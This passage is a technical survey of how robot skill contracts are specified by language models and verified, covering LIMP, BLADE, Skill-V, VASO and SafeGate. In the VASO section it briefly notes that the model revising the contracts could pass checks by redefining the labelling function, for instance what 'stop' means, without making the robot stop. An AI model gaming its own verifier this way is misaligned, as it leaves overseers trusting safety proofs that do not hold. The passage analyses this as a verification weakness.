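If C consists of a skill's invariant, postcondition and time budget, this is almost the definition of a satisfied contract given at the start, except that a skill must reach the required probability from every state that meets its precondition. Verifying a skill means showing that its policy belongs to the set. Two interpretations of a sentence produce two sets, and a policy may belong to one but not the other, so we must fix C before we can determine whether the policy satisfies the sentence.

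A contract can also be incomplete in two ways, according to Sajja and Zimmermann. It may be underspecified, so that it doesn't determine a unique policy, or it may be impossible to satisfy in some states, which leaves it unclear how to act. In robotics, underspecification is normal and mostly welcome, since it rarely matters whether the arm approaches from the left or the right. It causes trouble when the contract allows a policy that nobody wanted, such as one that puts the cup down on somebody's phone.

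Unsatisfiable states are more dangerous, because a VLA usually moves even when its instruction is impossible. If dishes cover the whole table, the contract for placing a cup gives no guidance. A contingency clause would help, such as one requiring the robot to keep holding the cup and report that there is no space. In Sajja and Zimmermann's simulated negotiations, language models did not add such clauses unless prompted, so a developer who asks a model to write skill contracts should probably ask for contingencies explicitly.

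### "Place the cup gently on the table"

An engineer formalising this sentence might start with the predicates on(cup, table) and ¬held(cup), which cover "place" and "on the table" fairly well. "Gently" needs a measurement and a limit. The engineer also has to add conditions left unstated because people take them for granted, such as the cup ending upright. The values below are illustrative.

| Words | What the engineer has to decide | Strict reading | Loose reading |
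|---|---|---|---|
| "gently" | Highest force between cup and table | 10 newtons | 30 newtons |
| "place" | How long the cup must stay put after release | 5 seconds | Half a second |
| "on the table" | How much of the base the table must support | All of it | Enough to stop it tipping |
| (not stated) | Greatest tilt from upright | 5 degrees | 20 degrees |

With the strict readings, the contract becomes:

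> always(force ≤ 10 N) ∧ eventually(on(cup, table) ∧ fully_supported(cup) ∧ ¬held(cup) ∧ tilt(cup) ≤ 5°, without a break for 5 s)

Four choices with two readings each make 16 contracts. If the arm sets the cup down with a peak force of 20 newtons and everything else goes perfectly, the run satisfies only eight of them.

A force limit that looks cautious can make the contract impossible to satisfy. A full cup weighing 500 grams presses on the table with about 4.9 newtons at rest. If the engineer had chosen a limit of 3 newtons, no policy could place that cup without breaking the contract, although an empty one weighing 150 grams would cause no difficulty. The engineer can find out by experiment what force chips the china, but not what the user meant by "gently". Someone who makes the request at night may mean "quietly", and a limit on the speed at contact might capture that better than a limit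 on force.

### How well language models write contracts

Writing these conditions by hand for every skill is slow, so developers would like a language model to do it. The most careful measurements of how well this works come from ordinary software. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) defines a task called NL2Contract, in which a model receives a Python function's name, parameters and description, but not its code, and writes preconditions and postconditions that a program can test.

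Richter and Wehrheim measured whether contracts were sound and complete. A contract is sound if its precondition admits only valid inputs and a correct program always meets its postcondition. It is complete if every faulty program breaks it on some input. Nobody can try every faulty program, so they tested completeness with a collection of incorrect solutions, with a median of 55 for each problem. To test soundness, they ran a tool called CrossHair for 60 seconds to search for a violation by the correct program. They counted a contract as sound if CrossHair found none, which is weaker than a proof.

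Three models each wrote ten contracts for each of 164 problems. For comparison, the same models were given an earlier method's prompt, which asks only for a postcondition.

| Model | Request | Passes the tests | Sound | Sound and complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Chat) | Postcondition only | 86.6% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 (Chat) | Full contract | 89.0% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o | Postcondition only | 75.9% | 13.4% | 3.8% |
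| GPT-4o | Full contract | 80.5% | 72.8% | 25.2% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | Postcondition only | 59.1% | 11.5% | 2.8% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | Full contract | 73.6% | 66.7% | 12.9% |

The models that wrote only postconditions tended to describe the output and leave out the input. One problem asks for the largest prime factor of a number n, assuming that n is greater than 1 and not prime. The postcondition checked that the result was prime and divided n, but not that it was the largest such factor, and it set no limits on n. It passed every test, but CrossHair reported a bug in the correct program for n = 1, which the problem excludes. Some of this bias arose because the models weren't asked for preconditions, but a postcondition can also refer to the input, and these rarely did.

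Both mistakes have close equivalents in robotics. Without the precondition that the gripper holds a cup, a tester might run the placing skill with an empty gripper and wrongly record the result as a failure of the skill. A postcondition that describes only the output, such as "a cup stands upright on the table", is already true if another cup was there at the start, so a robot that did nothing would pass. The postcondition has to refer to the cup that was in the gripper when the skill began.

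The percentages are weak evidence about robots. A Python function has exact inputs and usually returns the same result each time, so one violation of a sound contract proves a bug. A robot skill whose contract allows it to fail 5 per cent of the time can miss its postcondition once without breaking the contract. There is also no correct version of "place the cup gently" to compare a contract with, and descriptions of programming problems are seldom as vague as "gently". On the other hand, the newest of the three models, GPT-5, dates from 2025, and later models probably write better contracts.

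### LIMP: from an instruction to a temporal formula

Requirements about order, such as visiting one room before another, need a language like LTL, and a formula can be grammatical without having the intended meaning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models write valid LTL more than 90 per cent of the time and valid PDDL more than 96 per cent of the time, but on one PDDL benchmark only 25 to 34 per cent of the results had the intended meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) used grammar constraints and relevant examples to raise the share of valid LTL formulas written by a small model, Mistral-7B, from 10.0 to 92.8 per cent, but the share with the correct meaning rose only from 7.1 to 38.5 per cent.

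Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, break the translation into questions with fixed answers instead of generating the formula freely. A classifier can answer these questions on a robot with limited computing power. Fixed answers should prevent most grammatical errors, but a wrong answer still produces a valid formula with the wrong meaning.

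LIMP, a system that Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, built for a mobile robot, shows the whole path from a sentence to a plan. Take the instruction "Bring the green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it". A language model first writes an ordinary LTL formula in which the objects are plain names. A second prompt asks it to rewrite the formula with three predicates that correspond to the robot's skills: near, pick and release. With F for "eventually", the result is:

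> F( near(toy) ∧ F( pick(toy) ∧ F( near(board) ∧ F release(toy, board) ) ) )

The nesting fixes the order, since each step has to happen at or after the one before it. In the real formula, "board" is replaced by `whiteboard::isinfrontof(green_plush_toy)`, which keeps the sentence's description of the board. LIMP has eight such spatial relations, and one can be used inside another, as in a cabinet above a fridge that is next to a stove.

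To resolve the description, a detector finds every whiteboard and every green plush toy in images the robot took while mapping the building. Software locates them in three dimensions, tests each pair, and keeps the whiteboards in front of at least one toy. "In front of" means closer along one axis, as seen from the origin of the robot's map, so a user standing on the other side of the room may mean the opposite whiteboard. A developer can set the distance that counts as "near" once or let the language model infer it from the instruction.

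LIMP then turns the formula into an automaton (a diagram of the task's stages and the conditions for moving between them) and plans a path through it. The plan satisfies the formula by construction. Quartey's dissertation *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), which develops LIMP further, states that this guarantee holds only relative to the translated specification, its grounding in the scene and the modelled actions. A plan can therefore be provably correct even when the formula misstates the request.

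For this reason, LIMP can ask the user to check the translation. It lists the extracted objects with their spatial descriptions, then describes each stage of the task in English. For the toy, the first stage requires the robot to be near it but not yet have picked it up. The user confirms each list or types a correction, which LIMP sends to the language model with a request for a new formula. LIMP uses fixed rules to turn the formula into English, so the user sees what the formula contains rather than another model's paraphrase.

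The check works less well when the formula loses part of the instruction's meaning. LIMP's prompt restricts the model to the predicates near, pick and release, none of which concerns force. "Place the cup gently on the table" would probably become release(cup, table), and the user would have to notice that "gently" was missing from an otherwise sensible list. One of the test instructions forbids the robot to go to the elevator "once you have seen the front desk". The model has to translate "seen" as something like "been near", although a robot may see a desk from across the lobby.

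Quartey and colleagues tested LIMP with GPT-4 on 150 instructions in five real environments, without the user's check. They compared it with NLMap-SayCan, in which a language model plans directly. A plan counted as successful if it met every constraint in the instruction.

| Kind of instruction | LIMP: order as intended | LIMP: plan successful | NLMap-SayCan: plan successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed object descriptions (24) | 88% | 79% | 75% |
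| Complex or indirect wording (25) | 80% | 76% | 96% |
| Simple fixed phrasing (25) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex order (37) | 76% | 65% | 35% |
| Order and spatial descriptions (39) | 92% | 79% | 38% |

Formal logic helped most where order and avoidance mattered. It did worse on indirect requests, where the planner has to supply details the user left out. For example, a user mentions liking fruit and asks the robot to put something suitable on the yellow sofa. In the group with complex orders, the sequence of steps differed from what the user intended in 24 per cent of cases. Because the planner follows the formula, most of these errors must have entered when the request was translated into logic, and proving that the plan satisfies the formula could not have exposed them.

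### Starting from what the skill does

An engineer can derive the conditions from the skill's behaviour instead of formalising a sentence that the skill may not match. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) worked out which conditions a planner needs. They define a symbol as a name for a set of physical states, together with a test that the robot can run to decide whether it is in one of them. For example, AtTable13 names all the states in which the robot counts as being at a particular table.

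Their test for a plan resembles the condition for joining two skills, but it begins from a particular set of starting states, Z. Let I₁ and I₂ be the sets of states in which each skill can run, and Im(Z, 1) the set in which skill 1 might end after starting in Z. The robot can be certain of carrying out skill 1 and then skill 2 if and only if:

> Z ⊆ I₁ and Im(Z, 1) ⊆ I₂

The same test works for plans of any length. A planner that can represent every skill's I and calculate Im can therefore decide whether a plan will run, and any other correct test must express the same conditions. The precondition names the set of states in which the skill can run, rather than guessing at what the skill requires. This addresses the behaviour link directly. It also addresses the grounding link, since every symbol comes with its own test, though a robot that learns the test from data can still get it wrong.

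Calculating Im can be arbitrarily hard, so the method depends on skills with regular effects. The easiest skills to handle finish in the same small set of states wherever they start. For these, the planner needs only one comparison for each ordered pair of skills, and can store the results as a graph. A robot in a room full of objects needs a looser condition, in which a skill sets some variables and leaves the others alone. An arm that sometimes knocks over the neighbouring glass meets this condition only if the glass is among the variables the skill changes. Konidaris and colleagues also extend the theory from sets to probabilities, which suits learned policies better. They applied the approach to a real robot, which learned a symbol for an open cupboard door from its sensor data. The robot needed that symbol to predict whether it could pick up the bottle inside.

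The derived symbols distinguish only the states that matter for running a plan. If the cup doesn't break, the next skill works the same whether the arm set it down with 5 newtons or 25, so planning doesn't require a symbol for "gently", though the user may still care about the difference. The symbols also have no names, so someone has to decide that a particular cluster of sensor readings should appear in the planner's library as "the door is open". This translation from symbols to words still needs checking, just as a translation from words to symbols would.

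BLADE, which Liu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Behaviors from Demonstration and Language*, developed, combines words with recorded behaviour. It learns from demonstrations that people have divided into labelled segments, such as "place the kettle on the stove":

1. Software uses the gripper's state and the objects in view to describe each demonstration as a series of contacts, such as grasping or pushing.
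2. A language model reads the labels and contacts and proposes preconditions and effects for each behaviour, using a list of predicate names that people supply.
3. Software checks that the effects of earlier behaviours in each demonstration could satisfy the preconditions of later ones, and asks for a new proposal if they could not.
4. The proposals then label the camera images automatically. A behaviour's preconditions count as true before it starts and its effects as true after it ends, until another behaviour changes them.
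5. Neural networks learn from these labels to recognise each predicate in an image.

BLADE mainly addresses the grounding link, because it learns working classifiers for predicates such as turned-on(faucet) without anyone labelling images. To measure how much classification errors matter, Liu and colleagues compared the learned classifiers with perfect information from a simulator.

| Type of task | Learned classifiers | Perfect information |
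|---|---|---|
| Abstract goals | 68.3% | 76.1% |
| Something blocks the way | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| Objects hidden from view | 75.8% | 70.0% |

The small reversal in the last row is within the variation between runs, but the middle row shows that faulty predicates can halve a correct planner's successes. On a real robot arm, BLADE completed at least four of six runs for every type of new situation in two kitchen-like settings.

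Step 4 takes the language model's proposal as true, so if the model wrongly lists an effect, every image after that behaviour gets the wrong label and the classifier learns to confirm the mistake. Step 3 catches such a mistake only if it makes behaviours contradict each other. The demonstrations also show what a person achieved while controlling the arm, whereas the contract has to describe the policy trained on them. BLADE therefore assumes the behaviour link without testing it.

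*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the free text of a skill and adds an executable rubric. The text describes what the skill is for and how to carry it out. The rubric contains conditions for when the skill applies and weighted criteria that software can check against a run, such as required steps, forbidden actions and postconditions. A run passes if it earns at least 70 per cent of the available weight and breaks no criterion marked as hard.

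After each task, the software compares the rubric's verdict with the actual outcome. A pass on a failed task suggests that the rubric is too permissive, and a fail on a successful task suggests that it is too strict. A language model then proposes a revision. The software accepts the revision only if it preserves protected parts of the skill's meaning and predicts the outcomes of past runs at least as well as the old version on three measures. Without this check, the system committed 46 revisions, nine of which made at least one measure worse, and the agent succeeded in 75.0 per cent of tasks. With it, the system committed ten revisions and the agent succeeded in 95.3 per cent.

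These results come from ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text and supplies the true outcome of each one. Skill-V has not run on a physical robot, where the outcome would have to come from an evaluator that sometimes accepts failures. Skill-V addresses the translation link by testing the rubric against outcomes, so it can also lose requirements that the outcomes don't measure. Suppose the rubric for placing a cup limits the force to 10 newtons, but the recorded outcome covers only whether the cup is on the table. Every successful run at 20 newtons would then look like evidence that the limit is too strict, and revisions would gradually remove "gently" from the contract unless someone had protected it.

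### Checking the translation needs another statement of the intent

To decide whether a formula means what a sentence meant, a checker needs another expression of that meaning, such as a second sentence, another formula, a set of labelled runs or a correct program. Each of these can also be wrong, and checking it would require a third expression. Richter and Wehrheim found a small example in which a model's contract required a square-root function's error to be smaller than a given tolerance, but the reference program allowed an error equal to it. CrossHair could show that the two disagreed, but only the developer could decide which to change. The same problem applies to any generated link between words and propositions, including VASO's labelling function.

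The regress has to end with a statement that somebody accepts without further proof. The most direct way to get one is to ask the user, as LIMP does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that one system for writing LTL produced correct translations 44.4 per cent of the time on its own and 86.11 per cent when people could resolve ambiguities. In the remaining 14 per cent, reviewers probably missed the error or could not express the correction. A user can easily see that the robot has picked the wrong whiteboard, but few people know whether they want their cups placed with 10 newtons or 30. In a library of 30 skills with five conditions each, a reviewer would have to make 150 such decisions.

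Developers can reduce that burden by comparing independent translations. Two models formalise the same sentence, a program searches for a run that satisfies one formula and violates the other, and a person reviews only the disagreements. If each model were right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 4 per cent of cases, but real errors are unlikely to be independent. When asked only for postconditions, all three of Richter and Wehrheim's models left out the limits on inputs in at least three-quarters of their contracts, so any two would often have agreed on the omission. Asking the same model again has a similar weakness. GPT-5 wrote a sound full contract 81.1 per cent of the time, so if its errors were spread evenly, ten attempts would almost never all fail. They all failed on 10 per cent of the problems, which means that the errors cluster on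 particular descriptions.

With examples, the user doesn't have to read formal language. The user watches recordings of the robot placing a cup and marks each as gentle or not, and the engineer rejects any formula that disagrees with those labels. If a placement at 4 newtons is acceptable and one at 20 is too rough, the limit lies in between. Four more recordings, each at the middle of the remaining range, would narrow that range to one newton, provided that the user judges consistently and is reacting to force. But examples cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. In Richter and Wehrheim's tests, 86.6 per cent of GPT-5's postconditions agreed with every example, but only 13.0 per cent were sound. Similarly, if all the recordings showed empty cups, the engineer would not learn from them that a 3-newton limit makes it impossible to put down a full one.

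## Proving that a plan respects the contracts

Once somebody has accepted a set of formal conditions, a model checker can test a plan against them before the robot moves. The checker searches a formal model of the plan and the events that might interrupt it, such as a person walking into view. This model represents each skill by a label or its stated effects and leaves out the low-level policy.

### How VASO checks and revises a skill

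In *VASO*, a language model writes the skill contracts, which are then revised based on a model checker's verdicts. The researchers tested the method on the Jackal, a small wheeled robot, and on a quadcopter with PX4 flight software. Each skill has four parts. In the formulas, G means "always", F "eventually", X "at the next step" and → "implies".

| Part | Purpose | Example for the Jackal |
|---|---|---|
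| Global rules | Constraints on every skill | G(people_observed → X stop) |
| Local rule | The intended behaviour of this skill | F(no person and no obstacle) → F(not stop) |
| Labelling function | Code that ties each proposition to a sensor reading or command | `people_observed` is true when the object detector reports people |
| Plan template | A sample program for the planner to adapt | A loop that looks for people, then stops or drives on |

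Users supply the global rules and the robot's basic commands. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, writes the rest, and the loop then runs as follows:

1. The model checker NuSMV looks for at least one conceivable run that satisfies the local and global rules together. If there is none, GPT-5-nano rewrites the local rule.
2. The planner, GPT-4o-mini, reads the template and the task and writes a plan. For the Jackal this is a program, and for the quadcopter it is a list of velocities, one per second.
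3. Software compiles the plan into a transition system, a diagram with a state for each step and arrows to the steps that can follow. The labelling function determines which propositions are true in each state.
4. NuSMV searches the diagram for a run that breaks a rule.
5. If it finds one, software turns the result into a short message naming the broken rule. GPT-5-nano uses the message to revise the contract, and the loop returns to step 2.

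Most plan checkers use a counterexample only to reject the plan being checked. VASO puts the correction into the skill, so it also affects later plans. The weights of both language models stay fixed.

GPT-5-nano can revise the contract, including the labelling function that determines whether a plan passes. It could therefore raise the score by changing what "stop" means instead of making the robot stop. In both of the paper's worked examples, the reported correction changed the plan template.

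The consistency check in step 1 can also miss conflicts between rules. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5-nano wrote a local rule that sent the Jackal forward whenever there was no obstacle or a person was in view. This rule conflicts with the global rule about stopping for people, and the model replaced it after receiving feedback. But a run in which nobody appears satisfies both rules, so a search for a single satisfying run would not expose the conflict. To find it, the checker would have to examine runs in which a person appears, and include the constraint that the robot cannot stop and drive forward at the same time.

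### One rule and two plans

The rule G(people_observed → X stop) requires the robot to be stopped one step after any step at which a person is in view. Here are two invented plans for driving forward two steps and stopping. Plan A looks for people once:

```
if people_observed(): stop()
else: forward()
forward()
stop()
```

Plan B looks before each movement:

```
if people_observed(): stop()
else: forward()
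if people_observed(): stop()
else: forward()
stop()
```

Suppose that looking takes no time and that a person steps into view at step 1.

| Step | Person in view | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Standing still | Standing still |
| 1 | Yes | Forward | Forward |
| 2 | No | Forward, which breaks the rule | Stop |
| 3 | No | Stop | Stop |

In the model, a person can appear or leave at any step, so there are eight possible sequences for steps 0 to 2. Plan A breaks the rule in the four sequences with a person in view at step 1. Plan B follows it in all eight, and the robot stays still afterwards. In an empty corridor the robot moves identically under both plans, so a tester there would have no reason to prefer Plan B.

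Language models make this mistake. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini for a program to make a Jackal robot turn right at a junction. In one version, the robot stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. The model checker returned a run in which a second pedestrian arrived after the robot had stopped.

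A robot can also keep the rule by never moving, which is why *VASO* includes local rules. Its first template for driving the Jackal stopped permanently once a person or obstacle appeared, so the plan failed the local rule in the table above. After ten rounds of revision, the program kept checking and drove on when the way was clear. A quadcopter template had a less obvious fault, which was that it climbed at 1 metre per second for ten seconds when the rule required an altitude below 10 metres. The revised template climbed at half that speed.

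This kind of proof doesn't include how long a step lasts. The Jackal's `forward` command sets a speed of 0.3 metres per second. If each pass through the loop takes half a second, the robot can travel 15 centimetres between when a person appears and when the robot receives the command to stop.

### What VASO's scores measure

*VASO* evaluates 400 plans against 11 rules, five for the Jackal and six for the quadcopter. It applies each global rule to every plan for its robot, and each local rule only to plans from the relevant skill. Its main measure is a safety score, the share of rules that a plan satisfies. The paper also reports several similar percentages that measure different things.

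| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 89%, then 97% | Generated skills that passed the consistency check, before and after one rewrite |
| About 95% | Safety score of 100 plans from skills that had been through seven rounds of revision |
| 96.6% | Safety score in the main comparison with other planning methods |
| 97.2% | The headline figure for compliance with the rules, which the appendix also gives as the safety score in that comparison |

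The safety scores don't measure the share of plans that are safe. If every plan has to satisfy five rules, an average score of 97.2 per cent could mean that 14 per cent of plans break one rule each. If a robot runs only plans that pass the check, the scores also don't measure the risk to bystanders. They mainly show how often the planner would have to try again.

The results are good as a measure of planning. Fine-tuning a language model on verification results reached 93.5 per cent but took about four times as long to train. A method that revised an ordinary prompt instead of a structured skill levelled off near 85 per cent after ten rounds, whereas VASO passed 90 per cent within seven. The researchers also tested four finished skills on new but similar requests, such as an L-shaped route for a skill developed on straight lines and single turns. Safety scores were 92 to 100 per cent, and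 the plans completed 80 to 96 per cent of the tasks.

### How the labelling function affects the verdict

A rule for the quadcopter limits `velocity_change` to 1 metre per second between consecutive commands. The appendix of *VASO* includes a prompt for a competing planner that states this limit and gives an example answer starting with [1, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 0]. The three numbers in each command are the velocities north, east and down. *VASO* does not calculate whether the example keeps the limit. The calculation below shows that this depends on what "velocity change" means.

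| Meaning | Calculation | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the difference between the two vectors | √(1² + 1² + 0²) | 1.41 m/s | Breaks the rule |
| Largest change along one axis | max(1, 1, 0) | 1 m/s | Keeps the rule |
| Change in speed | 1 − 1 | 0 m/s | Keeps the rule |

VASO's labelling function uses the length of the difference, so its checker would reject the example. Planners that copied the example would have lost points, so the comparison may have been slightly unfair to them. This definition also affects VASO's skill for flying in a square. At a right-angled corner, the velocity changes by 1.41 times the speed, so a drone that doesn't slow down for corners must stay below about 0.71 metres per second. One of the requests used to develop the skill is for a square at 0.9 metres per second. A plan that holds this speed through the corners fails under VASO's definition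 but passes under either of the others.

NuSMV cannot determine which definition is right, because it receives only the resulting labels. The researchers call the labelling function "AI-generated and unverified" and state that the guarantee depends on it. Their example of a faulty function calculates a drone's speed from its horizontal movement alone. For the command (0.8, 0.6, −0.5) it returns exactly 1 metre per second, the permitted maximum, but the true speed is 1.12.

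The labelling code in the appendix has other weaknesses. For the Jackal, `speed` returns the last speed the program commanded, so a proof that the speed stays below 0.5 metres per second doesn't cover a robot rolling down a ramp. For the quadcopter, the printed code adds the downward velocity to the altitude when it should subtract it. The computed altitude of a climbing drone would be negative and could never exceed the 10-metre limit. But the checker rejected the climb to 10 metres, so the code that ran was presumably different.

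The researchers report that automatically generated labelling functions lowered the final safety score by less than 1 per cent compared with handwritten ones. That is reassuring about average safety, but a mistake in a labelling function can disable a rule for every plan that uses the skill, not just an occasional one.

### SafeGate: checking the request before the plan

VASO needs someone to write the global rules in advance, but a household request can involve a danger the rules don't cover. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which looks for hazards in each request and builds a contract from them. One sample command, "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", may be harmless if the daughter is an adult, but not if she is two.

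A language model first examines the command at three levels: the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. At each level it looks for four kinds of hazard: physical, psychological, operational (such as a load beyond the robot's limits) and consequential (such as an object left where someone could trip over it). It records how severe each hazard is and whether the robot can prevent it. It also lists missing information, such as the daughter's age. Software then matches the hazards to a library of templates that people wrote with the help of ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots.

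The decision itself uses fixed rules. The first one that applies determines the outcome:

1. Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that the robot cannot prevent.
2. Defer if nobody knows whether the robot can prevent a severe hazard.
3. Defer if a hazard has no template.
4. Defer if critical information is missing.
5. Defer if the model is unsure whether a critical hazard exists.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

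Deferring usually means asking the user a question. If a hazard has no template, the user has to add one. The rules always give the same decision for the same hazard report, but a language model writes that report, and the rules can't respond to a hazard the model leaves out.

For an authorised command, software combines the matching templates into a task safety contract with three kinds of condition: invariants, guards (preconditions for particular actions) and abort conditions (dangers that must never occur). For the coffee, the invariant might be that the cup stays upright. A guard might allow the robot to let go only when the recipient is holding the cup, and an abort condition might be a child within half a metre of the moving arm. The contract has no postcondition, so a plan that leaves the coffee in the kitchen could satisfy it.

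The planner receives the contract as instructions in ordinary language. A verifier then works through the plan symbolically. After each action, it updates a list of facts such as what the robot is holding, which objects are hot and how far away people are. It tests each invariant and abort condition in every state, and each guard just before its action. Obi and colleagues also check the constraints derived from the contract with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true at once. If repeated repairs fail, SafeGate rejects the command. A monitor checks the same conditions while the robot moves.

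Obi and colleagues tested the decision on a benchmark of 230 commands that experts had labelled safe, unsafe or ambiguous. They compared it with two language models working alone and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), SELP votes over several temporal-logic translations of a request and uses the result to constrain the plan. RoboGuard turns general safety rules into temporal logic for the current scene and corrects plans that conflict with them.

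| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands. If these were a random sample of the unsafe commands a robot might receive, the true rate of authorising such commands would be below about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The structured analysis mainly led the system to accept more harmless requests, such as fetching a towel, than GPT-4o alone did.

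It also made the system less likely to ask questions. The percentages imply that SafeGate deferred 13 of 46 ambiguous commands. Obi and colleagues suggest that it could resolve some of the others by reasoning, but they defined an ambiguous command as one where the right response is to ask for more information. By that definition, SafeGate was wrong on 33 of the 46 and GPT-4o alone on only four.

The second test used 30 scenarios in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. In ten, the danger came from a combination of individually harmless elements. In another ten, important information was missing, and in the last ten, the robot would have left the home in a dangerous state. SafeGate blocked all 30, whereas RoboGuard authorised 28, and SELP authorised all ten with missing information. But every scenario was hazardous, so a system that refused every command would also have scored perfectly.

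Neither test provides much evidence about the contracts. The benchmark covered only the steps up to the decision, and in the simulator SafeGate never authorised a command, so it had no plan to verify. Obi and colleagues used the contracts on a physical robot and found the invariants useful, but they report no success or failure rates. The numbers therefore support the gate, but plan verification still needs a comparable test.

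### Joining plans that have already passed

Checking a long plan as a whole can take a lot of computation. VASO and the earlier method of Yang and colleagues both allow every combination of true and false propositions and let any combination follow any other. Ten propositions give 1,024 combinations and about a million possible transitions, and 20 give about a million combinations and a trillion transitions. Model checkers have ways to avoid listing them all, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study that had used model checking on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

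Yang and colleagues therefore tried to prove that plans which are safe separately remain safe when a robot runs them in sequence. Their theorem concerns safety rules, meaning rules whose violation always becomes evident after a finite number of steps. It has two premises:

- Each plan satisfies the rule by itself.
- Take any history that has not broken the rule, and add the last state of the first plan and the first state of the second. The extended history still has not broken the rule.

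It follows that the combined plan satisfies the rule, and repeating the argument extends the result to a third plan, a fourth and so on. Ten driving plans can form 100,000 sequences of five, but the theorem requires checking only the ten plans and at most 100 ordered pairs.

The reasoning works for G(people_observed → X stop). A violation of this rule involves two neighbouring steps, which must be both in the first plan, both in the second, or one on each side of the join. The premises cover all three cases.

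Checking each plan and the join between them does not work for rules that depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a kitchen robot must never pick up a cup after touching raw meat. The first plan puts raw meat in a pan and moves the arm away, and the second starts with the arm at rest and picks up a cup. Each plan satisfies the rule by itself because neither involves both the meat and the cup. The check on the join also passes, because the robot touches nothing in the two states there. But when the robot runs the plans in sequence, it picks up the cup after touching the meat.

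This counterexample, which is not in the paper, exposes a gap in the proof. Yang and colleagues show that the first plan is safe up to and including the join, and that the rest of the second plan is safe on its own, but not that it is safe after everything in the first. An engineer can close the gap by adding a proposition such as `meat_touched`, which stays true until the robot washes its gripper, and checking the second plan from a starting state where it is true. The number of checks then grows with how much history the rules depend on.

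The theorem also doesn't establish that the second plan can start. It lacks the condition that one skill must end in a state from which the next can succeed, so a handoff can leave the arm in an unsuitable position. Even so, the theorem suits the driving tasks Yang and colleagues developed it for. Their rules concern whether the robot moves or stops one step after it observes something. They ran a plan combining verified turns and straight sections on a real Jackal robot without a violation.

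They also used the model checker to produce training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 100 plans selected only for satisfying the safety rules, whether or not they completed their tasks. This raised the share of driving plans that satisfied each rule to nearly 100 per cent. On other robots with different rules, the share rose by an average of 30 per cent.

### Checkers for missions and robot programs

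Some checkers test simpler properties than temporal rules. *SAGE* (2026) tracks the symbolic state through a plan and compares it with each action's preconditions, so it could catch a grasp with a full gripper, which the software of Salfity and colleagues accepts. The rules are about 250 lines of handwritten code, and the verifier never calls a language model. For a new robot, someone has to list what every action requires and changes, much as Nilsson and Fikes did for STRIPS.

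In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) check missions for farm robots against LTL formulas. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 writes the mission from a request, and another writes the formula from the same request. To keep their errors independent, the two copies may compare only the number of tasks they found. GPT-5 then checks whether sample runs that satisfy the formula match the request. If they do, the model checker SPIN tests the mission against the formula.

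Across 14 missions with five attempts each, the system produced a verified mission that matched the user's intention 63 times out of 70. All seven failures were on missions the researchers wrote themselves, and six involved indirect wording, such as "low" instead of "below 30°C". All 20 attempts at farmers' requests succeeded by the researchers' criteria. One of those requests was to plant 300 feet of long beans. This is apparently the same request the researchers mention for a row of that length in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. A robot that carried it out would leave the field. The language models had the field's dimensions, but the formula described the sequence of tasks, so SPIN had no boundary to check. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need constraints that apply to every mission.

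A map made before the robot starts can also be incomplete or out of date. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking a program in sections. In its system, VeBot, a language model writes the program in a small robot language. A compiler then checks for errors such as a missing parameter or a navigation command issued before the robot has started mapping. During execution, VeBot checks each command against the current map, for example whether a path is free or an object is within the arm's reach. If the destination is in an unexplored area, the robot drives to the nearest known reachable point, updates the map and continues checking from there.

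VeBot succeeded on more than 88 per cent of 35 simulated tasks with each of five language models, while earlier methods stayed below 60 per cent. It succeeded on 80 to 93 per cent of 15 tasks with a real robot, depending on the model. For the simulated tasks, Nie and colleagues counted a program as successful if it ran without errors or failures, so those rates do not measure how often the robot did what the user wanted.

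### What a plan proof assumes about the skills

The role of the skills is easiest to see in a system that reasons directly from contracts. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, verify plans for software agents that call tools such as airline booking systems. Their verifier, which uses the proof tool Dafny, keeps a formula Σ that describes everything known at the current point in the plan. For a tool with precondition P and postcondition Q, it works like this:

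> before the call, prove: Σ → P
>
> after the call, assume: Q

For a robot, the method can catch a plan in which one skill doesn't guarantee what the next requires. Suppose the contract for `move_to(cup)` guarantees only that the cup is visible, and `pick_up_from(cup, table)` requires `reachable(cup)`. The verifier cannot derive reachability from visibility, so it rejects the plan. An engineer might then add `reachable(cup)` to the postcondition of `move_to`. The proof would succeed, even if the robot still stopped too far away to reach the cup.

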